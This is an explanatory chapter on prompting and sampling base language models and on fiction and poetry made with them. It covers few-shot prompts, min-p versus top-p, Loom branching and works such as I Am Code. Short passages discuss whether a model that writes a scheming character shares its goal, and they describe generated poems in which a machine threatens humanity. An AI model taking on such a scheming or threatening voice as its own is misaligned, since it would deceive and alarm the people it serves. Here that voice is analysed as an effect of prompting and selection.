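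A prompt with one example can produce worse results than a prompt with none. In the translation test, adding one example lowered the colon format's score by between 5 and 6 points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuous story, so content from the example appeared in the next translation. They suggest adding context that marks the examples as separate cases, or using more examples.

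Reynolds and McDonell also argue that examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Translation supports this argument, since nobody could learn French from ten sentences, and a prompt with no examples can do as well as one with ten. The argument is weaker for a newly invented task, such as adding a nonsense syllable to every word, because the model has to get the rule from the examples, even if it already has a general skill at continuing patterns. Reynolds and McDonell do recommend examples for unusual formats.

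Some orders of the same examples work much better than others, even in large models, and a good order for one model may be a bad one for another. The simple formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each example as independent evidence about the task, and the product is the same in any order. Order may matter partly because real documents have an order, with harder problems at the end of an exercise, for instance. But it is difficult to explain from the documents why the same order helps one model and hurts another, and this difference points to quirks of the networks.

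Lists are also the simplest way to get ordinary helpful answers from a base model, a method called in-context alignment. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* puts a short description of a helpful assistant at the top, followed by as few as three questions with well-written answers and then the user's own question. The model then answers in the same manner. It copies the length and tone of the sample answers even where they don't suit the question. It also tends to invent the next question after answering, so this prompt also needs a stop sequence. The method has little appeal for a novelist because it brings back the assistant's voice.

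### Code as a frame

Some kinds of documents are likely to be accurate. The printed output in a programming tutorial, for example, is normally correct because the writer ran the program. GPT-3 users therefore tried to get sorted lists by writing prompts that imitated a lesson on Python's `list.sort()` function. They reasoned that GPT-3 would then predict what a computer prints rather than what a person might guess.

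*Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* (Aivean, 2021) is a script that tests Codex, OpenAI's model for code. The prompt is written like a tutorial. It explains in a few sentences what the sort function does, introduces an example, and then shows 20 random whole numbers between 0 and 100, a call to `list.sort()` and an arrow. Generation stops at the first line break, so Codex can't go on to write the tutorial's next paragraph. The script repeats this 20 times and counts how many numbers are out of place or missing.

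Later results make it doubtful that the code frame caused the improvement. In an informal test on lists of ten numbers, davinci-002 got about 60% of the lists right with either the Python prompt or a plain prompt without examples, but only about 25% with a prompt containing 32 solved examples. That drop is in line with the early reports about GPT-3. On the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, the differences between all these prompts were too small to measure.

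A broader comparison of three GPT models, including davinci and code-davinci-002, similarly found that code prompts didn't consistently beat text prompts on question answering, sentiment and summarisation. The style of the code made a large difference on some tasks. One would expect these results if code is another kind of document, useful when the wanted answer often appears in code.

The failures of code frames are also typical of code documents. After a function's name, the model may write the function's body instead of its result. It may add a comment that the rest is left as an exercise. If the prompt closes the code block, the model may write nothing, as in the completion traps described earlier.

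### Recombining examples

A list of examples can also produce new examples. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, build an evolutionary algorithm on this idea. In biology, crossover mixes the genes of two parents. Here the parents are pieces of text, and a program performs four steps:

1. It picks a few texts at random from a population.
2. It joins them into a prompt, one per line.
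3. It has a base model continue the list and takes each new line as a child.
4. It scores the children and keeps the best texts for the next round.

A new line that fits the list will usually share features with several of the lines above it, so the prompt doesn't need an instruction to combine them.

The simplest experiment used six-digit binary strings and an 800-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of base models. Meyerson and colleagues prompted the model 20 times with each set of example strings, called parents, and took three children per run, so a set could yield at most 60 new strings. The share of valid strings approached 100% as they added parents. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied one of them exactly.

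Children also resembled their parents. When all the parents were one step away from a string of ones, the children were closer to that string than to a string of zeros. When the team tried to evolve a string of ten ones, the language model succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while a conventional crossover operator written for such strings succeeded in all 20. Someone who has a good operator for a problem may as well use it, but the same few lines of language model code also work on sentences, image prompts and computer programs, for which good operators are hard to write.

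A harder experiment used language models to find a formula that fit a set of data points. The prompt began with "Below are 10 expressions that approximate the dataset:" but listed only seven, so the model would continue the document by writing the other three. With Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, the final formulas were about as good as those of gplearn, a standard tool for the task. A Pythia model of similar size did worse, because a model that has seen more formulas proposes better ones.

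The printed samples include failures that would ruin a piece of prose. In one, the model writes four more expressions, then the word "Answer" and advice about how the first line of the code should look, as on a help forum. In another, it keeps adding the same term over and over. Meyerson and colleagues could ignore these failures because their program kept at most three children per run and threw away any that it couldn't evaluate as a formula.

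A poet could use the same method by pasting in four short poems with a clear divider between them and letting the model write a fifth. The prompt is easy to adapt, but no program can check a poem the way it checks a formula, so a person has to notice when the new poem copies two lines from the third or turns into an editor's note on the collection. Using the best results as examples in later prompts will also make the poems more alike, unless the person keeps some that are unlike the rest.

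### Simulators and role play

These techniques all treat the model as able to continue the writing of many authors without being any of them. The simulator account turns this idea into a general theory. Heavy users of GPT-3 developed it, and it spread through discussions of AI alignment in 2022. It compares the model to the laws of physics. In this account, the text so far is the state of a small world, and the model supplies the rule that moves that world forward by one token. The characters in the text are simulacra, and the model is the simulator that produces them.

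A prompt can make a base model likely to write a character who schemes. According to the simulator account, it doesn't follow that the network shares the character's goal, since it will continue the character's enemy just as readily and will let the villain lose if the story so far makes that likely. Another important point in the account is that pretraining never feeds the model's own output back to it as input, so nothing rewards the model for steering a text towards something easier to predict.

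According to the account, a prompt should set up a process that leads to the answer. A prompt that begins a careful investigation, with room for false starts, may draw out more of the model's knowledge.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, set out a related account with McDonell and Reynolds in which a chatbot plays a role. This lets people use everyday words such as "believes" for the character without applying them to the network. On this view the model holds many possible characters at once, and the conversation gradually rules some of them out. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which one player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A person has one object in mind throughout, but a language model needn't have chosen one. If it generates the final reveal several times, it can name a different object each time, and each can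 fit all the earlier answers.

One objection to the simulator account is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a large number and then the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the number, which is far harder. Training on human text therefore doesn't cap a model's ability at human level, and "imitating the author" is a poor description of the computation. Defenders of the simulator account can accept all of this because their claim is about the text produced by sampling token after token. That text can read as an author would have written it even if the network doesn't work by stepping through a model of the author's mind.

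That reply leaves open whether the network contains separate characters at all. The mixture formula can't settle this, because it holds for any distribution once someone has chosen the labels. A 50% chance of "yes" could come from one undecided author or from an equal mix of two decided authors, one who says "yes" and one who says "no", and the next-token distribution would be the same. A longer text can distinguish these cases, because only a decided author stays consistent from one answer to the next. But even consistent text shows only that the output behaves as if it had an author. Finding a character inside the network requires measuring its internal activity, and proposals such as the persona selection model make stronger claims about what happens there.

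Critics also complain that the account can explain any output, because a good story can be attributed to a simulated novelist and a bad one to a simulated bad novelist. Fixing the personas in advance and deriving a number from the formula avoids this problem. In the prize example, the novelist had a weight of 0.1 before the header, so the model already gave any text at least a tenth of the probability it would have if the author were certainly the novelist. If the header helps only by identifying the author, it can therefore make text typical of the novelist at most ten times as likely, however long the text is. Most of that gain has to come in the first few sentences, because after those the prose itself identifies the novelist.

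A laboratory could check this by training a small model on texts by a few known authors in known proportions. A gain far above the limit would mean that the header does something other than pick out an author. The test is much weaker for a model trained on the web, because nobody knows the weight each persona starts with, and a very rare persona permits a very large gain.

Some behaviour fits no persona well. Hardly any person would add the same term to a formula dozens of times, as the model did in the crossover experiment, and no author's habits explain why an order of examples that works well for one model may not work for another. The simpler explanation is that the network predicts badly in unusual contexts, although one can always suppose that it is continuing a document full of repetitions. Someone writing a prompt may be able to fix a flat style by giving better evidence about the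 author, but to stop a loop they usually need to cut the text back or change how the program draws its tokens.

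## Sampling, branching and choosing continuations

A good prompt makes the right kind of document likely, but the text also depends on how a program picks each token and which continuations the user keeps. The program rules out some tokens before anyone reads the text, and the user then discards unwanted passages.

### Temperature and truncation

For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the network outputs a raw score $u_i$, called a logit. The program divides these scores by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities:

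$$P_T(i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Sampling at temperature $T=1$ uses the model's own next-token distribution. Any other temperature is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 therefore raises the probability of the most likely tokens relative to the rest, and a temperature above 1 lowers it. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

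Temperature leaves every token with some chance. Truncation methods remove tokens altogether and rescale the rest:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the likeliest token's probability.

Here is what each setting does to an invented distribution with only five tokens.

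| Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps three tokens because 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to 0.90. Min-p keeps four because its cutoff is a tenth of 0.50, or 0.05, and only the last token falls below that.

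When one token dominates, min-p can be stricter than top-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives an example in which the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 requires at least a tenth of the top token's probability, or 8%, so it keeps only the first token and discards a fifth of the total probability.

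Which tokens are kept also depends on whether the program applies temperature before or after truncation. If it applies a temperature of 2 first, top-p keeps four of the five tokens in the table and min-p keeps all five.

The difference is much larger with a vocabulary of realistic size. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 2, the top token's probability falls to about 1.3%, because each of the 50,000 others gains a little. Top-p at 0.9 would then keep about 45,000 tokens. Min-p at 0.1 would keep only the top token, because it compares each token's probability with the top token's, regardless of how many tokens there are.

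One can work out in general what min-p lets through after a change of temperature. With a fraction $b$, it keeps a token if

$$\frac{P(i)}{P_{\max}}\ge b^{\,T}$$

where the probabilities are the original ones. At $b=0.1$, a token needs a tenth of the leader's probability at temperature 1, a hundredth at temperature 2 and a thousandth at temperature 3. So min-p also becomes more permissive as the temperature rises, but a crowd of very unlikely tokens still can't get in.

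### Loops and derailments

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued for truncation in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p. They used GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter base model, to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and compared 5,000 continuations with human-written text.

| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Combined human and statistical score |
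|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% | – |
| Sampling without truncation | 22.7 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A passage counts as looping if it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three times or more. The last column combines readers' ratings of how typical a passage seems with the model's probabilities, and higher scores are better.

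Greedy decoding, which looks only one token ahead, ended in a loop almost three times out of four. Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several of the likeliest partial texts at every step, but this did not produce better text. With 32 partial texts, it continued a story about English-speaking unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to end the text immediately.

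This happens partly because the most likely text isn't typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is still very unlikely. People mix predictable words with surprising ones when they write, so a program that always picks the most likely word produces text unlike theirs, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

The other part is a feedback loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to another repetition. This held for most phrases they tried, including random ones. Once repeating is the most likely choice at every token, greedy decoding can never leave the loop. Random sampling can, though it may take a while. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the whole phrase repeats 35% of the time, and at 0.99 per token this rises to 90%.

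Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that larger models won't solve the problem, because people avoid stating the obvious and a model trained one word at a time can't capture this. The coin example supports this conjecture for greedy decoding. But people rarely write the same sentence five times in a row, so a model that gives a sixth repetition high probability is predicting badly, and better training could reduce that error.

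Sampling without truncation has the opposite problem, because it sometimes picks tokens that make no sense. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens at any given point, and although each is very unlikely, their combined probability is too high. If it is 1% at every step, the chance that a 500-token page contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 500, or 0.7%. At 0.1% per step, the chance rises to 61%. One bad token can spoil the rest of the page, since every later token depends on it. In one sample, GPT-2's news story about stranded whales contained the made-up word "umidauda" and described a mass migration of the creatures across Australia.

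*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives this practice a theoretical basis by proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. Models put some probability on the wrong tokens partly because their output layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every distribution exactly. The guarantee is modest, because a possible token can still be very odd. Truncation also removes some of the rare, unexpected words that make prose interesting.

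The table also shows how much the setting matters. Top-k with $k=40$ scored 0.19, but with $k=640$ it almost matched top-p. A fixed $k$ is awkward in principle, because a sentence can have hundreds of reasonable next words at one point and only one at the next, yet a well-chosen $k$ closed most of the gap. (The scores in the last column flatter both methods slightly. Holtzman and colleagues mixed in 10% of the untruncated distribution for this test, since the measure gives almost no credit to a method that makes some human words impossible.)

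### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for one of its few oral presentations. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it supports neither claim.

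On the GSM8K school maths problems, Mistral 7B solved 30.9% with min-p and 27.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, it solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Greedy decoding solved 39.4%, so min-p has a large lead only at a temperature where every sampler scores far below greedy decoding.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that the samplers had been tuned unevenly. Trying ten settings of one sampler and two of another, then reporting the best score for each, tends to favour the first even if the two are equally good. They ran nine models on GSM8K, in base and chat versions, at 31 temperatures and with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. Then they drew equal numbers of settings at random for each sampler and compared the best scores. Min-p did no better than the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

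This is the most direct evidence about base models in the dispute, but it compares the samplers only at their best settings. For maths, the best temperature is usually low, where truncation makes little difference. The comparison doesn't test whether min-p preserves accuracy at a temperature of 2, and maths scores don't measure the quality of stories.

Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The paper originally compared min-p only with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the published data that the participants had also rated stories sampled without truncation, and that these ratings made up a third of all scores. Nguyen and colleagues have since added them to their table.

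The original analysis also pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and had diversity scores around 2. Schaeffer and colleagues left that setting out and ran 12 tests, one for each combination of score, temperature and comparison sampler. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

These tests don't prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.06 and 0.74 points. However, every participant read the same three stories for each setting, so a difference might come from those particular stories rather than from the sampler. The study would have needed more stories, not more raters, to rule this out.

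Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study, partly because the software used in the first had applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncation at high temperatures. Participants read one full story per setting. At a temperature of 3, the story made with min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, compared with 1.2 for top-p at 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the same two settings scored 7.6 and 6.7, and sampling without truncation, which was tested twice, scored 7.2 and 7.4. Min-p kept the story readable at a temperature that made the others unreadable, but that story still scored lower than these stories at temperature 1.

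One result does suggest that raising the temperature increases diversity. The table gives min-p a diversity score of 7.8 at a temperature of 2, while no sampler scores above 7.0 at a temperature of 1. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the published data give 5.8 instead of 7.8, which would leave no clear gain. Each setting also has only one story, so the score can hardly measure how much separate outputs differ.

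A test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge has a similar weakness. GPT-4 Turbo compared stories from each sampler with stories sampled without truncation at a temperature of 1. Min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 1.5 won 56.5% of the time, the highest of 39 results. The same setting with a different random seed won 52.9%, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck. But top-p at 0.9 won only 2% at the same temperature, a gap too large for luck to explain.

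Min-p's one benefit therefore seems to be that it lets a user raise the temperature to 1.5 or 2 without the text becoming incoherent. With the usual top-p settings, text does become incoherent at those temperatures, for the reason shown in the example with 50,000 unlikely tokens. At any fixed temperature, truncation can only remove tokens, so min-p can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable. The studies don't show that the resulting text is better than what a well-tuned sampler produces at a temperature near 1. They also provide little evidence about fiction from base models, because the judged stories came from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model, and the human studies used the prompt "Write me a creative story?", which suits a chat model.

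Nguyen and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p. The figure had impressed several reviewers, but it came from a search with many false matches. They kept their main conclusions. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) gives one side's account of what came next. He writes that conferences have rejected the rebuttal several times and that one referred it for an ethics review.

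Schaeffer also objects to a conclusion that others have drawn from results with min-p. *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning 2025 study of how alike language models' outputs are, found that they stayed very similar with min-p and concluded that developers need to change training. Schaeffer replies that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so the result leaves other sampling methods untested. His objection to the inference is fair, but the study's finding about min-p stands.

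### Loom and branching

Sampling settings apply the same rule to every token, but a person can judge a whole passage. An early GPT-3 user built Loom so that people could make this kind of judgement as they write. An iOS app in development, also called *Loom*, traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell.

The user starts with a prompt and requests several continuations, for example eight of 150 tokens each. Loom shows them as branches from the same point. The user reads them, picks one, corrects a word or cuts a weak last sentence, and requests eight more from the new end of the text. The rejected branches stay in the tree, so if the story later goes wrong, the user can return to an earlier point and try a different branch.

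Branching is most useful where the model's distribution is broad, such as at the start of a scene or just before a character answers a question. In the middle of a fixed phrase, all eight branches would begin the same way. Short branches give the user more control but constantly interrupt the reading, and at one token per branch the user would be choosing every token from a list. Long branches show where a passage is heading, but one bad sentence can spoil an otherwise good branch.

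The best-documented current version is Loomsidian, a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. Pressing Ctrl and the space bar creates a set number of continuations from the cursor, according to the plugin's description, *Loom plugin for Obsidian*. A sidebar shows the tree, and a separate pane shows the full text of the current branch and its siblings. Obsidian Stats had counted 5,970 downloads by May 2026, so the audience is small. The supported services listed include OpenAI, Azure, Cohere and TextSynth, but the user still has to find a service that offers a base model.

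A user can also do without a special interface by using a program that sends the model a prompt, a length limit, a temperature and the number of continuations wanted, then saves the results. *Getting Started with Base Models* points out that the server included with llama.cpp returns only one continuation per request, and recommends vLLM for generating several at once. The guide's sample request sets the temperature to 0.7. Holtzman and colleagues found that temperatures below 0.9 made GPT-2 much more repetitive, so a user whose branches keep repeating themselves might start by raising the temperature.

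### The arithmetic of selection

If a fraction $q$ of continuations is acceptable to the user, the chance that at least one of $n$ will do is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each branch independently has a probability $q=0.2$ of being good enough for the user to continue from, the probability that at least one of eight branches is good enough is $1-0.8^8$, or about 0.83.

The effect of selection grows with the length of the text. Suppose a story has twenty passages and each is acceptable 20% of the time. Without selection, all twenty would be acceptable in about one of every 95 trillion ($5^{20}$) attempts. A user who selects at every step needs five continuations per passage on average, or about 100 in total, and the finished story omits the 80 or so that the user rejected.

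This calculation assumes that the branches are independent and that the success rate stays the same. The rate may rise after good passages, because they make good text more likely to follow. If all eight branches are nearly the same, as can happen with a chat model, eight attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

A user who chooses one of eight continuations contributes at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits of information, so twenty choices contribute at most 60 bits. The user can choose a given passage only if it is among the eight, and the chance of that is at most eight times its chance in a single draw. Over twenty rounds, selection can therefore make a particular text up to $8^{20}=2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) times as likely as it would be if the model wrote it straight through. Each extra batch the user requests raises the limit.

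The user's 60 bits make up about half a percent of the information in the whole text. Human web text had a perplexity of 12.4 for GPT-2, or about 3.6 bits per token, so twenty passages of 150 tokens contain roughly 11,000 bits. But bits are a poor measure of authorship, because the user is choosing turns in the plot and removing failures, which affect a reader's opinion far more than the choice between "big" and "large".

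An edit can add more information than a choice between continuations. If a user replaces a word with one to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, the change adds about 10 bits, about as much as three rounds of choosing among eight continuations. Six such words add as much as all twenty rounds. A few edits to a long story may therefore steer it more than their number suggests, especially since the model continues from the edited text.

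### What to disclose about a selected text

An unedited story made with Loom shows that the model can produce each passage, given the text before it, but not how often it does so. A curated book of base-model fiction is good evidence that a model can write well, but weak evidence that it usually does. The same applies to a single alarming continuation, which may be the first one the user saw or the worst of a thousand. If the user has also edited the text, it only partly shows what the model can produce.

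To judge such a text, a reader needs to know three things:

- The number of samples, including abandoned branches, discarded batches and earlier attempts with other prompts.
- The rule of selection, such as who chose, what they were looking for and whether they settled on this before reading.
- The edits, both to the continuations and to the prompt along the way.

The report should also include the model's exact name, the prompt and the sampling settings, since a continuation at a temperature of 0.7 and one at 1.5 are samples from different distributions. All of this fits in a short note, such as this invented example: "Trinity-Large-TrueBase, temperature 1, min-p 0.05. I chose one of eight 150-token continuations at each of 20 steps, for humour, after two false starts of five steps each. I changed 14 words and cut the last paragraph." A reader can work out from this note that the model generated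 240 continuations, of which 20 ended up in the story.

A Loom tree can provide much of this record, because it keeps the branches that the user rejected. Publishing the tree with the story would let readers look through the rejected passages and judge them. If the program overwrites the original wording, the user has to log edits separately.

A claim about what a model usually writes requires unselected samples. The researcher fixes the prompt, the settings and the number of samples in advance, then publishes all of them or a random subset. The number of samples matters even when every sample looks good. If all of 20 unselected pages are fine, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If all of 300 are fine, that upper limit falls to 1%.

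## Fiction, poetry and art made with base models

Writers and artists have used base models for poems, parodies, essays and games. The works differ widely in how much of the text a person wrote, and some come from models that had further training.

| Work | Date | Model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | from 2019 | GPT-2, later GPT-3 | Text adventures (at least for GPT-2) |
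| Gwern's GPT-3 samples | 2020 | GPT-3 | None |
| *Pharmako-AI* | 2020 | GPT-3 | None |
| "Ghosts" | 2021 | GPT-3 | Probably none |
| *I Am Code* | 2023 | code-davinci-002 | None as an assistant |
| Truth Terminal | 2024 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Chat logs |
| *A Living Poem* | 2025 | Technelegy, based on GPT models | The artist's own writing |

Vauhini Vara probably used a base model for her essay "Ghosts". She doesn't name the exact version of GPT-3, but OpenAI made InstructGPT the default only in January 2022, months after the essay appeared. The best-documented works date from 2020 to 2023, and their makers used OpenAI models that are no longer available to the public. Equally detailed accounts are hard to find for work made with current open models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Trinity-Large-TrueBase.

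### *I Am Code*

*I Am Code* (2023) is a book of poems that podcast producer Brent Katz, farmer Josh Morgenthau and comedy writer Simon Rich generated with code-davinci-002. Their friend Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, showed them the model at a wedding in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. They asked it for a poem by Philip Larkin and then searched the web to check that Larkin hadn't written it, according to a 2024 episode of the radio programme This American Life. Hachette Book Group's page for the book describes the model as an early, raw version of the one behind ChatGPT.

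The three friends soon got bored with imitations of famous poets, so they asked the model for poems in its own voice. Their prompt contained poems the model had already generated in the styles of poets they liked, followed by an instruction to continue as itself and write about its hardships, its joys and, above all, its ambivalence about the human world. Later they stopped giving explicit criticism and only told the model which poems they liked best. This feedback could affect the model only as part of the text it was continuing.

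The editors generated "thousands upon thousands of poems", according to The Daily Beast's *This Book of AI Poetry Should Scare the Hell Out of You*. They almost always used a temperature of 0.7, with a maximum length of 256 tokens (a little under 200 words), according to the book's author note, which the bookseller Schweitzer reproduces. The editors say they didn't alter any of the poems, according to *2024/070*, a 2024 blog review by tamaranth, so their contribution was the prompt and the selection. They kept only a small fraction of what they generated. If the pool had 5,000 poems and the book 100, for example, they would have kept one in 50.

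Many of the poems are spoken by an angry or frightened machine. In one, an algorithm stretches out its limbs like a spider in the dark. In another, written in capitals, the speaker accuses its editors of deleting its poems and warns that humanity will kneel. The model had no record of the discarded poems unless someone put it in the prompt, and a resentful author with meddling editors is a stock figure, so the accusation is not necessarily a comment on how the editors made the book, though it sounds like one.

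David Kestenbaum, the reporter for This American Life, suggested to Rich that the editors had steered the model into this voice. Rich replied that they had also asked it for a cheerful, upbeat poem about its feelings toward humans. The model wrote a poem whose speaker claims to be God, threatens to end the world and then repeats one line indefinitely. Rich accepts that the model probably learned this voice from science fiction.

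The cheerful request is a weak test of steering because it still names an AI as the author and humans as the subject. Given the mixture of authors described earlier, those two cues already make science fiction more likely. A better test would keep the cheerful request, change the byline to a human name and compare a few dozen poems from each version. The editors think selecting the happiest poems and feeding those back to the model would have produced a different book, although Morgenthau suspects it would have been harder.

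The repeated line also has a simpler cause, the sampling temperature. Suppose a five-token line has started to repeat, and at each token the model gives the repetition a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the line repeats ten more times in about 0.5% of runs. At the editors' temperature of 0.7, this happens in about 12% of runs. A reader might take the repetition for obsession, although the lower temperature made it much more likely.

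Opinions of the poems were mixed. The editors approached established poets, most of whom weren't interested. Sharon Olds, a Pulitzer Prize winner, said the poems were good enough to get their author waitlisted for a graduate writing programme. tamaranth found some quite good and others amusingly bad, and had trouble sensing any personality.

The radio episode is too narrow to show that newer models write worse poems, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. During the interview, Kestenbaum asked ChatGPT for headlines in the style of The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and Rich found them unfunny. Kestenbaum also quotes a cheerful rhyming poem that ChatGPT wrote about itself. But Selsam had meanwhile sent Rich jokes from a newer, unreleased model, and Rich thought some of them were good enough for The Onion, whereas he had called code-davinci-002's jokes "sub-professional". The newer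 model was probably the base version of GPT-4, since Rich referred to an unreleased model as "base4" in a 2023 essay for Time.

The episode thus contrasts base models with chat models rather than old models with new ones. However, it compares Rich's favourite headlines with whatever ChatGPT produced on the spot.

### Gwern's poems and parodies

In *GPT-3*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected a large set of samples from the model in June 2020. They include parodies of Harry Potter and a recreation of a scene by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem in which a machine composes poems to order. Gwern had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry. OpenAI didn't yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-3, so all of the new samples relied on prompts alone, but Gwern judged the poems better than the fine-tuned GPT-2's.

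Gwern also estimated how many poems had to be read to find one worth showing. It was 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2 and about five, or perhaps three, with GPT-3.

These are one reader's estimates, made without a fixed standard for what counts as good. They apply only once the prompt is working well and exclude earlier failed prompts. Still, few accounts of creative work with base models give any figure for discarded text, and a tenfold or greater improvement is too large to attribute to a change in the reader's mood.

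When someone shows GPT-3 failing at a task, Gwern replies that a different prompt might have succeeded. This is fair, because one bad sample doesn't prove that the model can't do better, but finding a better prompt takes human work. If a skilled writer spends a week finding a prompt that produces a good poem, the writer deserves much of the credit for the poem.

### "Ghosts" and *Pharmako-AI*

Vara used GPT-3 to write "Ghosts", about her sister's death, which she had been unable to approach on her own. It came out in *The Believer*, a literary magazine, and then in *Best American Essays 2022*, according to LitHub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*. "Ghosts" consists of nine attempts at the same story. Each time, Vara deleted what GPT-3 had written, added to her own text and asked the model to continue from a later point.

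Vara's first opening didn't say that her sister had died, and GPT-3's continuation ended with the sister "doing great now". After Vara added the death and her grief, the next continuation mentioned the loss but made Vara a runner who raised money for a cancer charity. In *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), excerpted on RealClearInvestigations, she remembers the language changing on the fourth or fifth attempt, after which GPT-3 described grief in words that felt truer to her.

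The early failures are easy to explain by the kinds of web pages that mention a relative's cancer. Many are about recovery or fundraising, and a short opening does little to rule them out. With each attempt, Vara supplied more facts and more of her own prose, which made a literary memoir more likely. It's impossible to tell from the nine attempts which mattered more, or how much of the improvement was luck, because she printed only one continuation for each.

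The GPT-3 passage Vara admired most describes her sister taking her hand in the car, the hand that Vara is now writing with. This never happened, and in *Searches*, her 2025 book, Vara calls it "a kind of wish fulfillment". *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers*, an excerpt from the book, explains that such falsehoods drove her to replace the model's words with her own, so that her share of the text grew with each attempt. *The Believer* printed the essay with GPT-3's words as its last lines, but Vara rewrote the ending for the book and removed those lines.

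She thinks the model arguably helped her write better, though it did so by provoking her. In *Processing*, an interview about the book, she doubts she could have resisted the model's suggestions 20 years earlier, when she was starting out.

K Allado-McDowell kept far more of the model's text in *Pharmako-AI*, a book of essays, stories and poems written with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Allado-McDowell, who had founded a programme for artists at Google, would begin a reflection on language or ecology, let GPT-3 continue it, and then reply. Different typefaces mark the two contributions, so readers can see where an idea first appears and which of the two developed it, but not what text was discarded. A reflective essay can also change subject in ways that would ruin a detective story.

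### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon turned the same kind of exchange into a game. A player types an action, such as opening a door. The program adds it to the story so far, and the model writes what happens next. Nick Walton launched the game in 2019 with a version of GPT-2 that he had fine-tuned on text adventures. In 2020 his company, Latitude, added Dragon, a stronger setting built on GPT-3. The game later also became known for a dispute over moderation.

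Ordinary adventure games accept only actions that a designer has foreseen, but AI Dungeon lets players type anything, and the model can usually continue the story. Its memory is limited, however. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, so if each turn added 100 tokens, an event would drop out of the model's input after about 20 turns. A character who had died could then reappear alive. Players could pin important facts, which the program inserted into every prompt, but they had to know in advance what would matter.

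AI Dungeon players can undo a turn or request another version, much as Loom users can. Most players never publish the result. A scene that makes no sense can still be fun for the player who caused it, so AI Dungeon can succeed as a game even when its prose isn't good enough for a book.

### Models trained on an artist's own material

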